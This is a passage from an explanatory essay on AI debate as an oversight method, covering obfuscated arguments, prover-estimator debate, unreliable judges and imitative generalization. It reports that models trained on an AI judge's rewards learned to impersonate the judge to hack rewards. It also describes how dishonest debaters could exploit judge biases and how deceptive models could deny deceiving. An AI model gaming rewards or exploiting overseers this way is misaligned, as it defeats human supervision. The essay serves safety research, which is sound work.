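3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how the truth of one depends on the truth of the others.
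4. A random draw from these probabilities labels each subclaim true or false. A fixed rule, such as "all must be true", turns the labels into a verdict on the claim. The prover gains if the verdict differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction the prover predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the debaters repeat steps 2 to 4 for it.
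6. When they reach a leaf, the judge decides whether it is true, and this decision takes the place of the random draw.

Whatever the prover gains, the estimator loses.

Step 4 tests whether the estimator is consistent. Suppose it gives a claim a 90% chance of being true, and the prover says this is too high. If the estimator's probabilities for the subclaims imply only 50%, the prover gains an average of 0.4 times the stakes for that round. If they imply 90%, the prover gains nothing on average.

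The stakes grow by a factor of ρ in every round, where ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to errors in its subclaims. The paper calls the inverse, r = 1/ρ, the reward ratio. If ρ is 4 and the debaters split the claim twice, the stakes are 1/64 for the opening answer, 1/16 and 1/4 for the two splits, and 1 for the judge's decision on the leaf.

### Why a lying prover gains almost nothing

Suppose the prover makes a claim that depends on 1,000 subclaims all being true. Exactly one is false, so the main claim is false, but neither debater knows which subclaim is wrong. The estimator can say that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be the one. This gives the main claim a 0% chance of being true and each subclaim a 99.9% chance. These probabilities are consistent, so the prover gains nothing from the first split.

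The prover now has to choose a subclaim and say whether 99.9% is too high or too low. It will almost certainly choose a true subclaim, for which 99.9% is slightly too low. If it always says "too low", it gains 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the other one, which averages out to zero, as does always saying "too high". To gain on average, the prover would have to know which subclaim was false. But the protocol assumes that the debaters share their knowledge, so the estimator would know too and would give that subclaim a low probability.

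The estimator can therefore win the debate about RSA-2048 without finding a factor. It runs a primality test, assigns the prover's claim a probability of zero, and spreads its uncertainty about where the factors lie across the ranges.

The general proof also covers provers who partly know where the flaw is. It shows that some estimator can give probabilities that the prover cannot distinguish from the truth. The construction starts with an estimator that assigns equal probability to every combination of answers. If the prover can detect errors in the estimator's probabilities, an adjustment reduces those errors, and the process repeats. This method is called online gradient descent, and a standard result limits how many adjustments it needs. The finished estimator therefore needs a limited amount of computation beyond the prover's own.

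Nobody can carry out this construction, because each adjustment requires the true answers. It proves that a good estimator exists, but training has to find one another way. The bound on the estimator's computation also contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each split. This factor is 32,768 for five subclaims and more than a billion for ten, so the example with 1,000 subclaims is only an illustration.

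The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so a lie may still succeed in a particular debate. It also requires an estimator that has adapted to the prover's current strategy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating the estimator several times for each update of the prover. If the prover is a much stronger model than the estimator, it may have knowledge that the estimator lacks, and the guarantee no longer applies.

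### Why an honest prover needs stability

A dishonest estimator can use the same figures against an honest prover. Suppose all 1,000 subclaims are true, so the main claim is true too. The estimator again says that the main claim is certainly false and that one subclaim is false, though it can't say which. Its figures are still consistent, and the probability it gives each subclaim is off by only 0.1 percentage points.

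With the stakes given above, the prover loses the opening reward of 1/64 (about 0.0156) when the estimator lies about the main claim. The prover then picks a subclaim, and the estimator switches to telling the truth about it. The prover gains only 0.001 × 1/4 = 0.00025 from this step, so the estimator has benefited from lying.

The estimator gave the same probabilities in both examples, although one argument was false and the other correct. The rules can't reward the honest prover here without also rewarding the dishonest one, so both lose. To win, an honest prover has to find an argument in which small errors about the subclaims can't produce a large error about the claim.

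Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this ρ-stability. Suppose that each subclaim has at most a probability ε of receiving the wrong answer. A split is ρ-stable if, for every value of ε and every possible pattern of errors,

P(the verdict on the claim is wrong) ≤ ρ × ε.

If ρ is 4 and each subclaim has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the verdict on the claim has at most a 4% chance of being wrong.

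Stability and the growing stakes together make lying unprofitable for the estimator. Suppose ρ is 4 and the estimator says that a true main claim is certainly false. To stay consistent at the first split, it must be wrong by at least 1/4 about some subclaim, and the honest prover picks the subclaim with the largest error. At the second split, it must be wrong by at least 1/16. If the estimator switches to the truth at the first split, it loses 1 × 1/16. If it waits until the second, it loses at least 1/4 × 1/4, and if the judge exposes it at the leaf, it loses at least 1/16 × 1. So it loses at least 1/16 whenever the lie ends, which is four times the 1/64 it gained by lying about the main claim.

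An argument's stability depends on how its steps combine. Suppose five independent steps each have a 90% chance of being right. If the conclusion requires all of them, it has a 59% chance of being right. If it requires only a majority, it has a 99% chance. The formal definition doesn't assume independence, so it must allow for the worst pattern of errors. When all five steps must hold, the worst case is that errors never occur together, because each one then ruins the conclusion separately. When a majority is enough, the worst case is that errors always come in threes.

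| What the conclusion requires | Chance it is right if errors are independent | Chance it is right under the worst pattern of errors | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five steps | 59% | 50% | 5 |
| At least three of the five | 99% | 83% | 5/3 |

In practice, an honest prover would have to look for overlapping evidence. For example, a programmer defending a large change to a program could supply many tests. The estimator might doubt that any one test shows much, but still accept that the code probably works if they all pass.

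A claim can be unstable without depending on a long list of steps. A commenter on the protocol gave the example of whether the world's largest person is male. If a random man is larger than a random woman slightly more than half the time, the largest of several billion people is almost certainly a man. Estimating that probability at 49% instead of 51% could therefore reverse the answer.

The theorem needs stable arguments for nearly every question. In the example with ρ = 4 and two splits, guaranteeing that the prover answers at least 95% of questions correctly requires a stable argument for all but at most one question in 6,400. The prover must also know the answer to every subclaim, with the same limit on exceptions. If training failed because these conditions didn't hold, researchers could at least detect the failure, because the prover's average reward would stay below a known threshold.

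### Independent evidence

The first version of the paper, from June 2025, included a way to make some arguments stable. It used the mathematician John von Neumann's idea for building reliable machines from unreliable parts, in which several parts do the same job and the machine goes by the majority. In a debate, the prover would support each subclaim with several pieces of evidence, and the majority would decide. If five independent pieces are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right about 99% of the time. Doing this at every level keeps errors from building up.

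The improvement disappears if a shared flaw means that all five pieces of evidence are always right or wrong together, because the majority is then right only 90% of the time. For example, five studies of caffeine might look independent to a layperson, but a specialist might know that they all used the same unreliable memory test. The specialist could point this out, and the judge could check it. But the specialist might only have a sense, from years of reading such studies, that they tend to be wrong together. The judge would then have to assess an intuitive step to find out whether the argument was stable.

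The protocol's announcement left three questions open: whether a judge given three pieces of evidence could accurately say whether they were independent, when independent evidence exists in practice, and whether an argument can be stable without it.

The July 2026 revision corrects an error in the original main theorem by defining stability using only each subclaim's own probability, rather than its probability given the answers to other subclaims. The revision also leaves out the von Neumann construction. Under the new definition, a majority vote doesn't reliably reduce errors, and the worst pattern of errors can almost double them.

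Brown-Cohen and colleagues now suggest that different kinds of claims may need different treatment. Mathematical claims often depend on every step, so the debaters could prove them in Lean. They could use prover-estimator debate for claims in fields such as empirical science, where many pieces of uncertain evidence support the same conclusion. The paper calls this an optimistic hope, since it isn't clear that all important problems fall into these two groups.

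### Barnes's objection

Barnes was impressed by the technical work in the 2025 paper, but she didn't think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She thought the protocol didn't solve the examples she and Christiano gave in 2020. She also found the word "avoiding" in the title misleading. The revised paper keeps the title, but its abstract describes the protocol as mitigating the problem.

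Barnes had always seen obfuscation as a completeness problem. The difficulty is accepting correct arguments that look like obfuscated ones. Prover-estimator debate accepts such arguments only if they are stable.

One person suggested in reply that Barnes might be unusual in having already seen the problem this way, and that most people who knew about obfuscated arguments should learn something significant from the paper. The same person asked whether her real concern was that the proof shows only that a suitable estimator exists. The authors had already said they didn't know whether most questions have stable arguments.

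Barnes described two kinds of hope. The first is that obfuscation rarely causes trouble in practice. Her method of constructing obfuscated arguments might not work for every false claim, or most of what debaters know might be supported by a short, stable argument. Christiano's problem of translating without bilingual speakers is a case where debaters' knowledge has no such argument, but such cases may be rare. She also thought it plausible that the honest debaters in her experiments had used the wrong tactics, and could have made their arguments more stable with independent lines of evidence.

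Barnes's second hope is for a protocol that can tell whether the debaters would notice a flaw in an argument if there were one. They would notice one in the proof of the primality test, for example, but not in the argument that RSA-2048 has no factors. Such a protocol could accept a large, unstable argument whenever the debaters would have noticed a flaw in it. She noted that even this protocol would miss anything a model knows but can't support with an argument people understand.

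The replies agreed that researchers should find out how often stable arguments exist, and one proposed a dataset of "proof advice" questions to do this. Models already seem to apply some of what they learn on checkable problems to looser ones, and the same reply added that the practical value of debate depends on how much it would cost to make this more reliable by training them to debate.

### A test with trained language models

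Guan and Hou's *When Debate Fails* (2026) describes the first attempt to train language models in prover-estimator debate from start to finish. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that are often several thousand words long. The prover defended one of the answers, and a larger commercial model replaced the human judge. The judge model checked each leaf several times and took the majority verdict.

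The prover and estimator began as identical copies of a Llama model with one billion parameters, very small by current standards. The researchers updated the estimator after every batch of debates to make its probabilities more accurate. They updated the prover with reinforcement learning, but only once every five batches, to give the estimator time to adapt.

Neither model learned much. The estimator's errors varied widely from batch to batch with no steady improvement, and its accuracy stayed at around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and it behaved hardly any differently from the original model. Models with three billion and eight billion parameters did no better. The largest took four days to complete 120 rounds of training.

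A sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model suggests why. The prover's first subclaim didn't properly represent the main claim, and the next one had little to do with the first. The estimator's probabilities stayed near 50%, even though it could read the passage. Checking the last subclaim in such a debate reveals almost nothing about the original answer, so the rewards give neither model much to learn from.

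Guan and Hou argue that the failure came from a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way language models learn, not merely from scale, but their experiment doesn't establish this. They also list small models, limited computing power and shallow debates among the likely causes, and a model that can't break a question into relevant parts would do badly under any debate rules. They report no results for the ordinary debate they had planned as a comparison, so it isn't clear whether the estimator helped or hurt.

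The experiment also didn't test whether the protocol prevents obfuscation, because it included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws and didn't measure obfuscation. It failed because the models couldn't learn to play the game even without such arguments. Guan and Hou recommend checking that the judge's verdicts are consistent, then training the estimator separately, and testing obfuscation only once both models can learn.

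### Later protocols

Some proposals borrow rules from human debate. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, responds to experiments in which a model acting as the critic saved its strongest objection for the last turn, when nobody could answer it. American policy debate, a competitive format for schools and universities, prevents this by banning new arguments in the closing speeches. It also gives each side time to cross-examine the other.

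In a reply, a former competitor who now works on AI debate explained why this wouldn't help with obfuscation. Human teams have to present their whole case in their opening speeches, whereas the theory of AI debate deals with arguments too large to write out. They recommended letting a debater give up part of its reward for another round in which to answer a late objection, similar to what Barnes and Christiano had done. An extra round helps a debater that has an answer, but not one that can't find the flaw in its opponent's argument.

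Li and colleagues change the second debater's task. The first debater splits its claim into subclaims and says which are true. The second debater calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those answers, using a measure equivalent to ρ. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit, the first debater loses immediately. Otherwise, the second debater picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities taken from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

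Suppose the first debater claims that 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion, and a majority is enough. If the conclusion is false, at least 17 of those 66 papers must be unsound or fail to support it. A paper picked at random from the 66 will therefore be one of these at least a quarter of the time, so the sensitivity is just below 4. If the debater had claimed support from only 50 papers, the sensitivity would be 50. For an argument in which every subclaim must be true, the sensitivity equals the number of subclaims.

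With a limit of 4 and five rounds, the second debater will catch a lie in at least one of every 1,024 debates, on average. About 4,700 debates on the same question would give it a 99% chance of catching the lie at least once. A full search of a tree with 99 subclaims at every split would have to check about 9.5 billion leaves.

This protocol has stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate. Its guarantees hold for each question separately, and honesty is the best strategy whatever the other debater does. The second debater doesn't have to work out which subclaims are false or how likely each one is. But the protocol works for exactly the same problems, so an honest debater whose only argument is unstable still loses.

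Li and colleagues also prove that, for a given argument tree, no protocol can do substantially better if it uses human judgement only as a black box. They suggest that a future protocol might use the second debater's ability to solve the same problems as the first, which would be close to Barnes's second hope. It might also use some knowledge of how human judgement works, though they think it implausible that anyone could read that judgement like computer code.

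### When the judge can't assess the leaf

All of these protocols end with the judge deciding whether a leaf is true. In prover-estimator debate, this decision has the highest stakes. In the example with two splits, they are 64 times those of the opening answer. If the judge can't assess the leaf, the debaters do best by predicting what the judge will say. The estimator must then keep its earlier probabilities consistent with that prediction, so any mistake by the judge also affects the main claim.

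In the dispute about energy and forces, for example, an honest prover knows which step the estimator has misjudged and can point to it directly. But if the judge's answer is no better than a coin toss, an estimator that gives the step a 50% chance loses nothing on average, whatever the prover says.

More evidence helps only if the judge can assess it better than chance. Suppose the prover supports the step with five independent claims, and the judge is right about each one 60% of the time. By going with the majority, the judge will be right about the step 68% of the time. If the judge is right about each claim only half the time, the majority is no better than a guess. At 40%, the majority is right only 32% of the time, so the extra evidence makes the judge less accurate.

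A consistent bias in the judge gives a dishonest prover more to exploit. One commenter on prover-estimator debate imagined judges who tend to believe positively worded claims and doubt negatively worded ones. Since the prover writes the subclaims, it could word them so that the judge's answers contradicted each other. The estimator would then lose whether it disagreed with the judge or was inconsistent. The reply was that debate is a quick way of exploring a large tree of human judgements, so if those judgements are biased, even checking every leaf might give an unsafe answer.

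Even a few mistakes by the judge may also do more damage than expected. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), a mathematical study, found that the learner's accuracy can suffer disproportionately when the judge isn't fully reliable.

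## Remedies for intuitive steps

Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood test came back positive. When researchers asked how they knew, the nurses at first couldn't say. Suppose a debate about a baby's treatment depends on one nurse's statement that the baby is infected. Searching the argument further would only lead the debaters back to that statement, and the judge would still have no reason to believe or reject it.

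The nurse's record with earlier babies might supply a reason, or a second nurse could take over as judge. Researchers can also try to write down what the nurse knows so that the judge can read it, and in this case they succeeded. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), describe how interviewers asked the nurses about particular incidents and drew up a list of cues from their answers. Some of the cues were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, and the researchers built a training programme on them. A judge with that list could check the nurse's statement cue by cue, so the step would no longer be intuitive.

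### Testing the source by its record

Kahneman, who mostly studied errors in expert judgement, and Klein, who mostly studied experts who got things right, expected to disagree but agreed on two conditions for trusting an intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, and the expert must have had the chance to learn them through long practice with rapid, clear feedback. A burning building probably gives early signs that it will collapse, so an experienced fire commander's hunch deserves some trust. A trader's hunch about a share price deserves much less, because the price would already reflect any public information that could predict it. The expert's own confidence is a poor guide, because a mistaken intuition can feel just as certain as a skilled one.

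An AI debater may meet these conditions for one task and not for a closely related one. A language model gets immediate feedback during training on which word comes next, but in Christiano's translation problem it gets none on whether its English explanation of a Klingon sentence is right. Kahneman and Klein call the human version of this "fractionated expertise" and consider it the norm among professionals. Auditors who are skilled with accounts receivable may be much worse at noticing signs of fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail.

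If the answers to similar questions are known, the judge can directly measure how often a debater's intuitions about them are right. Two debaters that are copies of one network share the same track record, so the judge has to test the network outside the debate, before either copy is assigned a side.

Suppose a debater thinks the data in a caffeine study look invented. To check how reliable that intuition is, the judge tests a copy of the model that hasn't seen the debate on 100 older studies that investigators found to be fabricated and 100 that other groups replicated. The copy classifies 90 of each group correctly. The chance that the disputed study is fabricated also depends on how common fabrication is. If one new study in 50 is fabricated, then 1,000 new studies will include 20 fabricated and 980 genuine ones. The model will flag 18 of the fabricated studies and 98 of the genuine ones,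 so its suspicion raises the chance that a study is fabricated from 2% to about 16%, not to 90%. That is useful evidence, but it doesn't settle the debate.

The judge also has to decide which past studies count as similar. Suppose ten of the 200 were about stimulants, and the model was right about six of them. One debater will cite the 90% success rate for all 200, and the other will cite the 60% for stimulants. Ten cases are too few to give a reliable rate, because six correct answers out of ten are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. A wider group gives a more precise estimate, but the studies in it are less relevant to the question. If choosing the group takes expertise, the judge faces another intuitive step. The judge could fix the group before the debate, which would stop the debaters from picking whichever one suited them, but might still choose a bad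 group for the question.

Even a long track record on similar cases can mislead. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling patients' tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands, he gave them the disease he predicted. A model that predicts which business plans will succeed could build a misleading record in the same way if investors funded only the plans it recommended.

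A judge with many past cases to consult may not need the intuition. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared experts' judgements with those of mechanical rules. The rules did better in 63 studies and worse in eight, with no difference in 65. The debaters could replace the disputed intuition with a simple rule, which the judge can read and test on the past cases. This works best where the cues are weak and people apply them inconsistently, though the rules are often wrong there too.

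For many questions that matter in overseeing an AI system, such as what a plan will do over the next twenty years, nobody has a useful record. Kahneman and Klein point to Philip Tetlock's study of long-term political forecasts, in which experienced experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. They conclude that such forecasting is impossible because history is too complex. In a debate, that would be a reason to give little weight to either side's intuition, but it wouldn't help the judge choose between plans.

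### Judges with the expertise

A judge with the right experience can assess an intuitive step directly, and may not need to be as skilled as the debaters. According to Kahneman and Klein, the chess champions Fischer and Kasparov recognised patterns that other grandmasters couldn't find on their own, yet even weaker players could see that the champions were right when led through the position. Similarly, few people can quickly think of a word that goes with "dive", "light" and "rocket", but everyone accepts "sky" once they hear it. An expert judge might therefore be able to follow debaters who are somewhat better than any expert. The chess comparison is imperfect, though, because a debate judge also hears a second debater arguing for the opposite conclusion.

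Expert judgement is expensive. Mastering a field takes so long that a developer would have to hire experts rather than train its own. If a training run produced 10,000 intuitive steps and each took an expert half an hour, the work would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years for one person full-time. A model that imitates the expert could give most of the verdicts, but the debaters would then learn to satisfy the model, even when its verdicts were wrong.

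Long experience doesn't guarantee that an expert is worth hiring. Kahneman and Klein cite a review that found real expertise among physicists, mathematicians, accountants and test pilots, but poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, court judges and intelligence analysts. Researchers who study experts at work usually ask colleagues to identify them. That is reasonable for fire captains, whose colleagues can see how far a fire spreads, but it fails when colleagues are divided over the disputed step itself, as with the abc conjecture.

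The remedy also fails when an AI system knows more than any person. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list "expertise-limited verification" among five bottlenecks in human supervision, and expect AI systems to operate increasingly beyond unaided human expertise. If a model has learned to judge protein structures in a way that no biologist can, there is no human expert to hire. Another AI system might have the necessary experience, but the judge would need a reason to trust it.

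### Imitative generalization

When nobody has the expertise, researchers could try to extract it from the data in a form that people can use. Paul Christiano's *Learning the prior* (2020) proposes a way to do this, and Beth Barnes's *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (2021) explains a simplified version. A computer searches for a written hypothesis that accounts for the data, while people judge how plausible the hypothesis is and what it implies about each example.

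Barnes's example is a set of dog photographs labeled by breed. The people who will label new photographs know what dogs are but can't tell the breeds apart, and no guidebook exists. Every husky in the labeled photographs is standing on snow, but some of the new photographs show huskies on grass. A neural network trained in the usual way might learn that a husky is a large, fluffy dog resembling a wolf, or it might just as well learn that "husky" means a picture with many white pixels in the lower half. Both rules fit the labeled photographs, but the second will fail to identify huskies on grass.

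In imitative generalization, the hypothesis Z is a set of instructions for recognising each breed. The search looks for the Z with the highest value of

log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z),

where the sum runs over every marked photograph x and its breed y. Prior(Z) is how likely people think the instructions are to be right before they see the data. P(y | x, Z) is the probability that a person who accepts the instructions would give to breed y on seeing photograph x. The people never have to take in the whole dataset, because they consider only one photograph at a time.

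Suppose there are 100 husky photographs, and a person following either rule gives the correct breed a probability of 95% each time. The natural logarithms of these probabilities sum to about −5.1 for both rules. Suppose also that people give the rule about wolf-like dogs a prior probability of 1 in 100 and the rule about white pixels 1 in 100,000, since breed names usually refer to the animal rather than the background. The logarithms of these priors are about −4.6 and −11.5, so the totals are −9.7 and −16.6. The rule about wolf-like dogs is therefore 1,000 times as probable as the rule about white pixels, entirely because of the human prior.

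People then use the winning instructions to label a random sample of the new photographs, and a model trained to imitate them labels the rest. The model only has to handle photographs from the same collection as its training examples, because people have already made the risky move from snow to grass. During the search, other models learn to predict people's judgements, because nobody could rate every candidate by hand. Barnes also suggests asking people which of two hypotheses is more plausible, since they would struggle to give an exact probability.

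Debaters could use the result as a shared reference book. Barnes explained to Filan that one pass over the data would produce a single Z that could be used in every later debate. The judge could then settle a dispute about whether energy or forces works better by looking up that kind of problem in Z. A reader asked whether it would be simpler to train a model to explain its predictions and to penalise explanations that sound fishy. The reply was that nothing would make those explanations match the reasoning behind the predictions. In imitative generalization, people make the predictions from Z, so Z has to contain whatever they need.

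A little data can outweigh the human prior. Three added photographs of small, smooth-haired dogs in snow, mislabelled "husky", could be enough. If the snow rule gives each label a probability of 95% and the other rule gives it 5%, each mistake favours the snow rule by a factor of 19. Together they favour it by a factor of nearly 7,000, which outweighs the prior preference of 1,000 to one for the other rule. Barnes told Filan that she worried about a more dangerous version of this in ordinary training. Mistakes in the training data favour a model that reasons about how the data was produced over one that honestly describes the world, because only the first will predict the mistakes.

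A related problem is that Z could be a single instruction to copy the output of a large neural network, which would fit the data extremely well but teach people nothing. Giving such a Z a very low prior would hardly matter with a large dataset. If the network gives the right label a probability of 96% and a person with good written instructions gives it 95%, then over a million photographs the sum favours the network by about 10,500, whereas a prior preference of a million to one for the instructions adds only 14. The written instructions will therefore score higher only if people using them can match the network almost exactly.

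It may be impossible to write instructions that capture everything the network has learned. Even for dog breeds, showing someone examples works better than describing them, and it is much less clear how anyone would write instructions about protein folding. Barnes therefore considers using a neural network with notes on what its parts do, such as "this neuron detects dog ears". She compares this to helping a blind person label photographs. Written instructions would have to cover the image pixel by pixel, but the person could do the task with labelled detectors for ears, tails and coats. People would still have to catch false notes. If someone had labelled a snow detector "husky", the label would fit the training data, but a person might notice that the detector took no input from the ears or coat. Barnes says it isn't clear what kind of notes would let a person understand everything such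 a network had learned.

In the comments on Christiano's post, Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out that a model could behave well on all the sampled questions and still, on very rare occasions, give a catastrophic answer later. Christiano agreed that the method secures only good average quality and wouldn't remove every ordinary weakness of machine learning. He defended it by saying that without it, people wouldn't know enough to tell a good answer from a bad one.

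### Reading a hypothesis the size of a library

A page of instructions might cover the common dog breeds, but a hypothesis containing everything a powerful model has learned could fill a library. Christiano suggested that two models could debate what to predict about a particular case, assuming the hypothesis is true. They would quote the few relevant passages, so the judge would never have to understand the rest.

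Someone still has to judge whether the library as a whole is plausible. Suppose it contains a million sentences, one of which is a false assumption that makes a dangerous plan look safe. If neither debater can find the false sentence, the library works as an obfuscated argument, so the remedy for intuitive steps has led back to the other failure. Judging the library in separate parts doesn't solve this, because two sentences can each be plausible alone but contradict each other, and a million sentences form about 500 billion pairs.

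In his replies to readers, Christiano said he had moved away from the idea of a Z much larger than the neural network. One reader thought he was referring to obfuscated arguments. Christiano now expected Z to be about the same size as the network, and assumed for now that people could read it in detail. That is a large assumption, since a person who examined one number a second, without sleeping, would need about 32 years to read a network with a billion parameters. He also worried that finding a readable Z of that size might in some sense just restate the original problem.

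### When the judge is wrong in a consistent way

Imitative generalization relies on people's sense of what is plausible, and an expert judge relies on their own experience. Either can be wrong in the same direction every time. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published a sketch of a safety case (a structured argument that an AI system is safe enough to use) for a system trained by debate. One of its main assumptions is "good human input", meaning that people, or the models that stand in for them, reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that come up in debates. The Institute expects random mistakes to cancel out over many training examples, so its concern is systematic ones.

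In an experiment that Kahneman and Klein describe, 29 clinicians read personality-test profiles and judged whether each patient was psychotic or neurotic. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg then fitted a simple formula to each clinician's judgements. On new cases, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it came from, because it applied the same criteria every time. A model that imitates a debate judge might improve on the judge in the same way. But a formula fitted to a clinician who gives too much weight to one part of the test will repeat that error.

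The institute's sketch proposes testing judges in fields such as mathematics, where researchers know the answers. It concedes that good results there may not carry over to other subjects, and that researchers can't look for biases they don't know about. It also acknowledges that intuitive steps may narrow the range of questions debate can answer.

Irving has proposed a change to the rules for cases where people make few systematic errors but nobody knows where those errors are. One debater defends a claim and the other attacks it. The attacker may mark kinds of questions as ones that people get wrong and replace the judge's answers to them. The marked questions can make up at most a fraction ε of some reference collection. If both debaters had unlimited computing power, the defender would win exactly when it had an argument that survived any pattern of errors within that limit.

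Suppose that judges tend to believe data presented in neat tables. An honest attacker who can tell that a table is invented could mark questions about neat tables and overrule the judge. A dishonest attacker could do the same to a genuine table. A true claim that depends entirely on that table would then lose, but one with several other kinds of support might survive. Prover-estimator debate has a similar drawback, since only stable arguments win there.

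The proposal depends heavily on the reference collection. If it consists of questions from ordinary life, a low error rate guarantees little, because debaters can steer disputes towards the kinds of question that judges get wrong. Researchers could instead use the questions that debates produce, which they can observe, but they would then have to assume that people answer those unusual questions well. One reader saw a problem even with a small ε. The judgements that bear on any single dispute are such a tiny share of all possible questions that an attacker could mark every one of them and stay within the limit.

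Readers also asked how to choose ε when nobody knows the correct answers. One suggestion was to give a sample of questions to larger teams of experts with more time. Another was to raise ε until debate stopped producing useful results and then lower it a little, which would base ε on what is practical rather than what is safe.

Wei Dai objected to the safety case because debates might confront judges with questions unlike any they had considered before. A person might give a confused answer or need a long period of philosophical reflection. Some questions might even affect people the way jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its rules, affect AI systems. Irving replied that a protocol could report uncertainty when its questions differed too much from familiar ones. He compared this with Newtonian physics, which is wrong at very high speeds but is still useful to people who know the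 range in which it has been tested. Dai answered that people can't say where their philosophical theories stop being reliable and are hard to talk out of wrong ones.

Irving's approach would also leave some knowledge unused. If an AI system understood a better theory than people did, the protocol would give no answer to questions that needed that theory. Irving accepted that this would limit what people could do with the system, and that it could be fatal in a contest winnable only with the better theory, though he thought there was a fair chance that the world wasn't like that. For an intuitive step, giving no answer avoids a false verdict but sets aside an intuition that may be true.

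### From checkable questions to looser ones

Debate might not need to resolve every intuitive step if models kept the honest habits they learned on questions people can check when they answered looser questions. Jacob Pfau, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, gives as one example the question of which experiment to run next to test a debate protocol. From experience with current models, he expects language models to keep generalizing usefully in this way, but he was proposing research on the subject, not reporting results.

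Barnes warns that a model may learn to say what a person would say rather than what is true, and that a perfect score on checkable questions wouldn't reveal the difference. Kahneman and Klein describe a related problem in human experts. Financial analysts may be good at judging whether a firm will do well commercially but not whether its shares are underpriced, and their success at the first task can make them overconfident about the second.

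Pfau's proposed dataset of "proof advice" questions would test debate on judgements of mathematical taste. A typical question asks whether a textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X. The debaters can see the textbook's proof, but the judge can't. A dishonest debater can present a different proof that is also valid, so checking the mathematics doesn't settle the question. The honest debater has to appeal to what makes a proof natural or clear, which mathematicians learn to judge through practice. The researchers know the answer from the textbook, so they can measure how often the judge is right. Good results would show that debate can handle some matters of taste when an answer exists, but they would be weaker evidence about questions that have no answer to look up.

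### Knowledge with no argument people can follow

Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when people can't check the report. A model might predict that a plan will do serious harm because it recognises a pattern across millions of examples that no person could follow. If there are no similar plans with known outcomes, the model has no track record of such predictions. A reader of its hypothesis also wouldn't be able to see why the pattern matters.

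A comment on *notes on learning the prior* mentions restricting a model to act only on knowledge that people can interpret. This would itself require something like a solution to the problem, because developers would have to separate that knowledge from everything else that influences the model. They would also lose the use of the rest of what the model knows, including any warning it can't explain.

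Barnes told Filan that extracting everything a model knows would be enough for oversight, but that she hoped it wouldn't be necessary. The most important question may be whether the model is deceiving the people who use it. Asking the model doesn't help, because a deceptive model can deny it. She thought even crude methods of inspecting a network could be useful. They might reveal that it was considering a category of things it had no reason to consider, or that it was planning when its task didn't call for a plan. Such a sign could give people grounds to stop the model without judging whether its intuition was right.

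## What experiments with AI debaters show about each failure

People devised the known examples of obfuscated arguments, and the best examples of intuitive steps come from human experts, so only experiments can show how often AI debaters run into either failure. Most experiments so far measure whether a debate helps a weak judge recognise right answers, and a poor score can have many causes. A task can reveal obfuscation only if the arguments may contain a flaw that the critic can't find, and it can reveal an intuitive step only if the dispute may depend on something the judge lacks the experience to assess.

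Early experiments met neither condition. They used QuALITY, the set of questions about long passages that Guan and Hou later used. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) recounts that short debates between people in 2022 didn't make judges significantly more accurate. In 2023, debates between skilled people helped, but debates between GPT-4 models didn't. In 2024, debates between stronger models helped weaker judges who couldn't see the passage. A debater in these experiments could win by quoting the decisive sentence. The benefit shrank when the judge could also read the passage, so *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests that some of it came from finding evidence, not from checking arguments better. Newer experiments use tasks that the judge can see in full, and several train the debaters.

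### Training debaters on mathematics

When an AI judge supplies the rewards in training, a model tends to learn tricks that earn high rewards without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. Kenton and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested whether a critic could prevent this on competition mathematics problems.

One copy of a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model solved each problem, and another copy criticised the solution in at most 50, 100 or 150 words. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout. It gave eight separate verdicts on whether the final answer was right. If six favoured the solver, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. For comparison, the researchers trained one group of models on the judge's verdicts with no critic, and another model on the correct answers.

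On problems kept out of training, accuracy peaked at 72.6% with the judge alone, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers. More importantly, after the peak, accuracy held steady with debate but fell with the judge alone, even as the rewards kept rising. The models without a critic had learned to impersonate the judge or an opponent in their solutions. About 90% of their solutions did this by 30% of the way through training, and the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

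These solutions are short enough for the critic to check every line, unlike an obfuscated argument, which is too large to search. The critic could still miss a mistake in a hard problem. The disputes also don't depend on long experience, since a derivation can settle a competition problem and the judge solves about two-thirds of the problems unaided.

A side experiment bears more directly on the difference between the two failures. The researchers stopped training the solver and used the correct answers to train only the critic. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for leading the judge to the right verdict.

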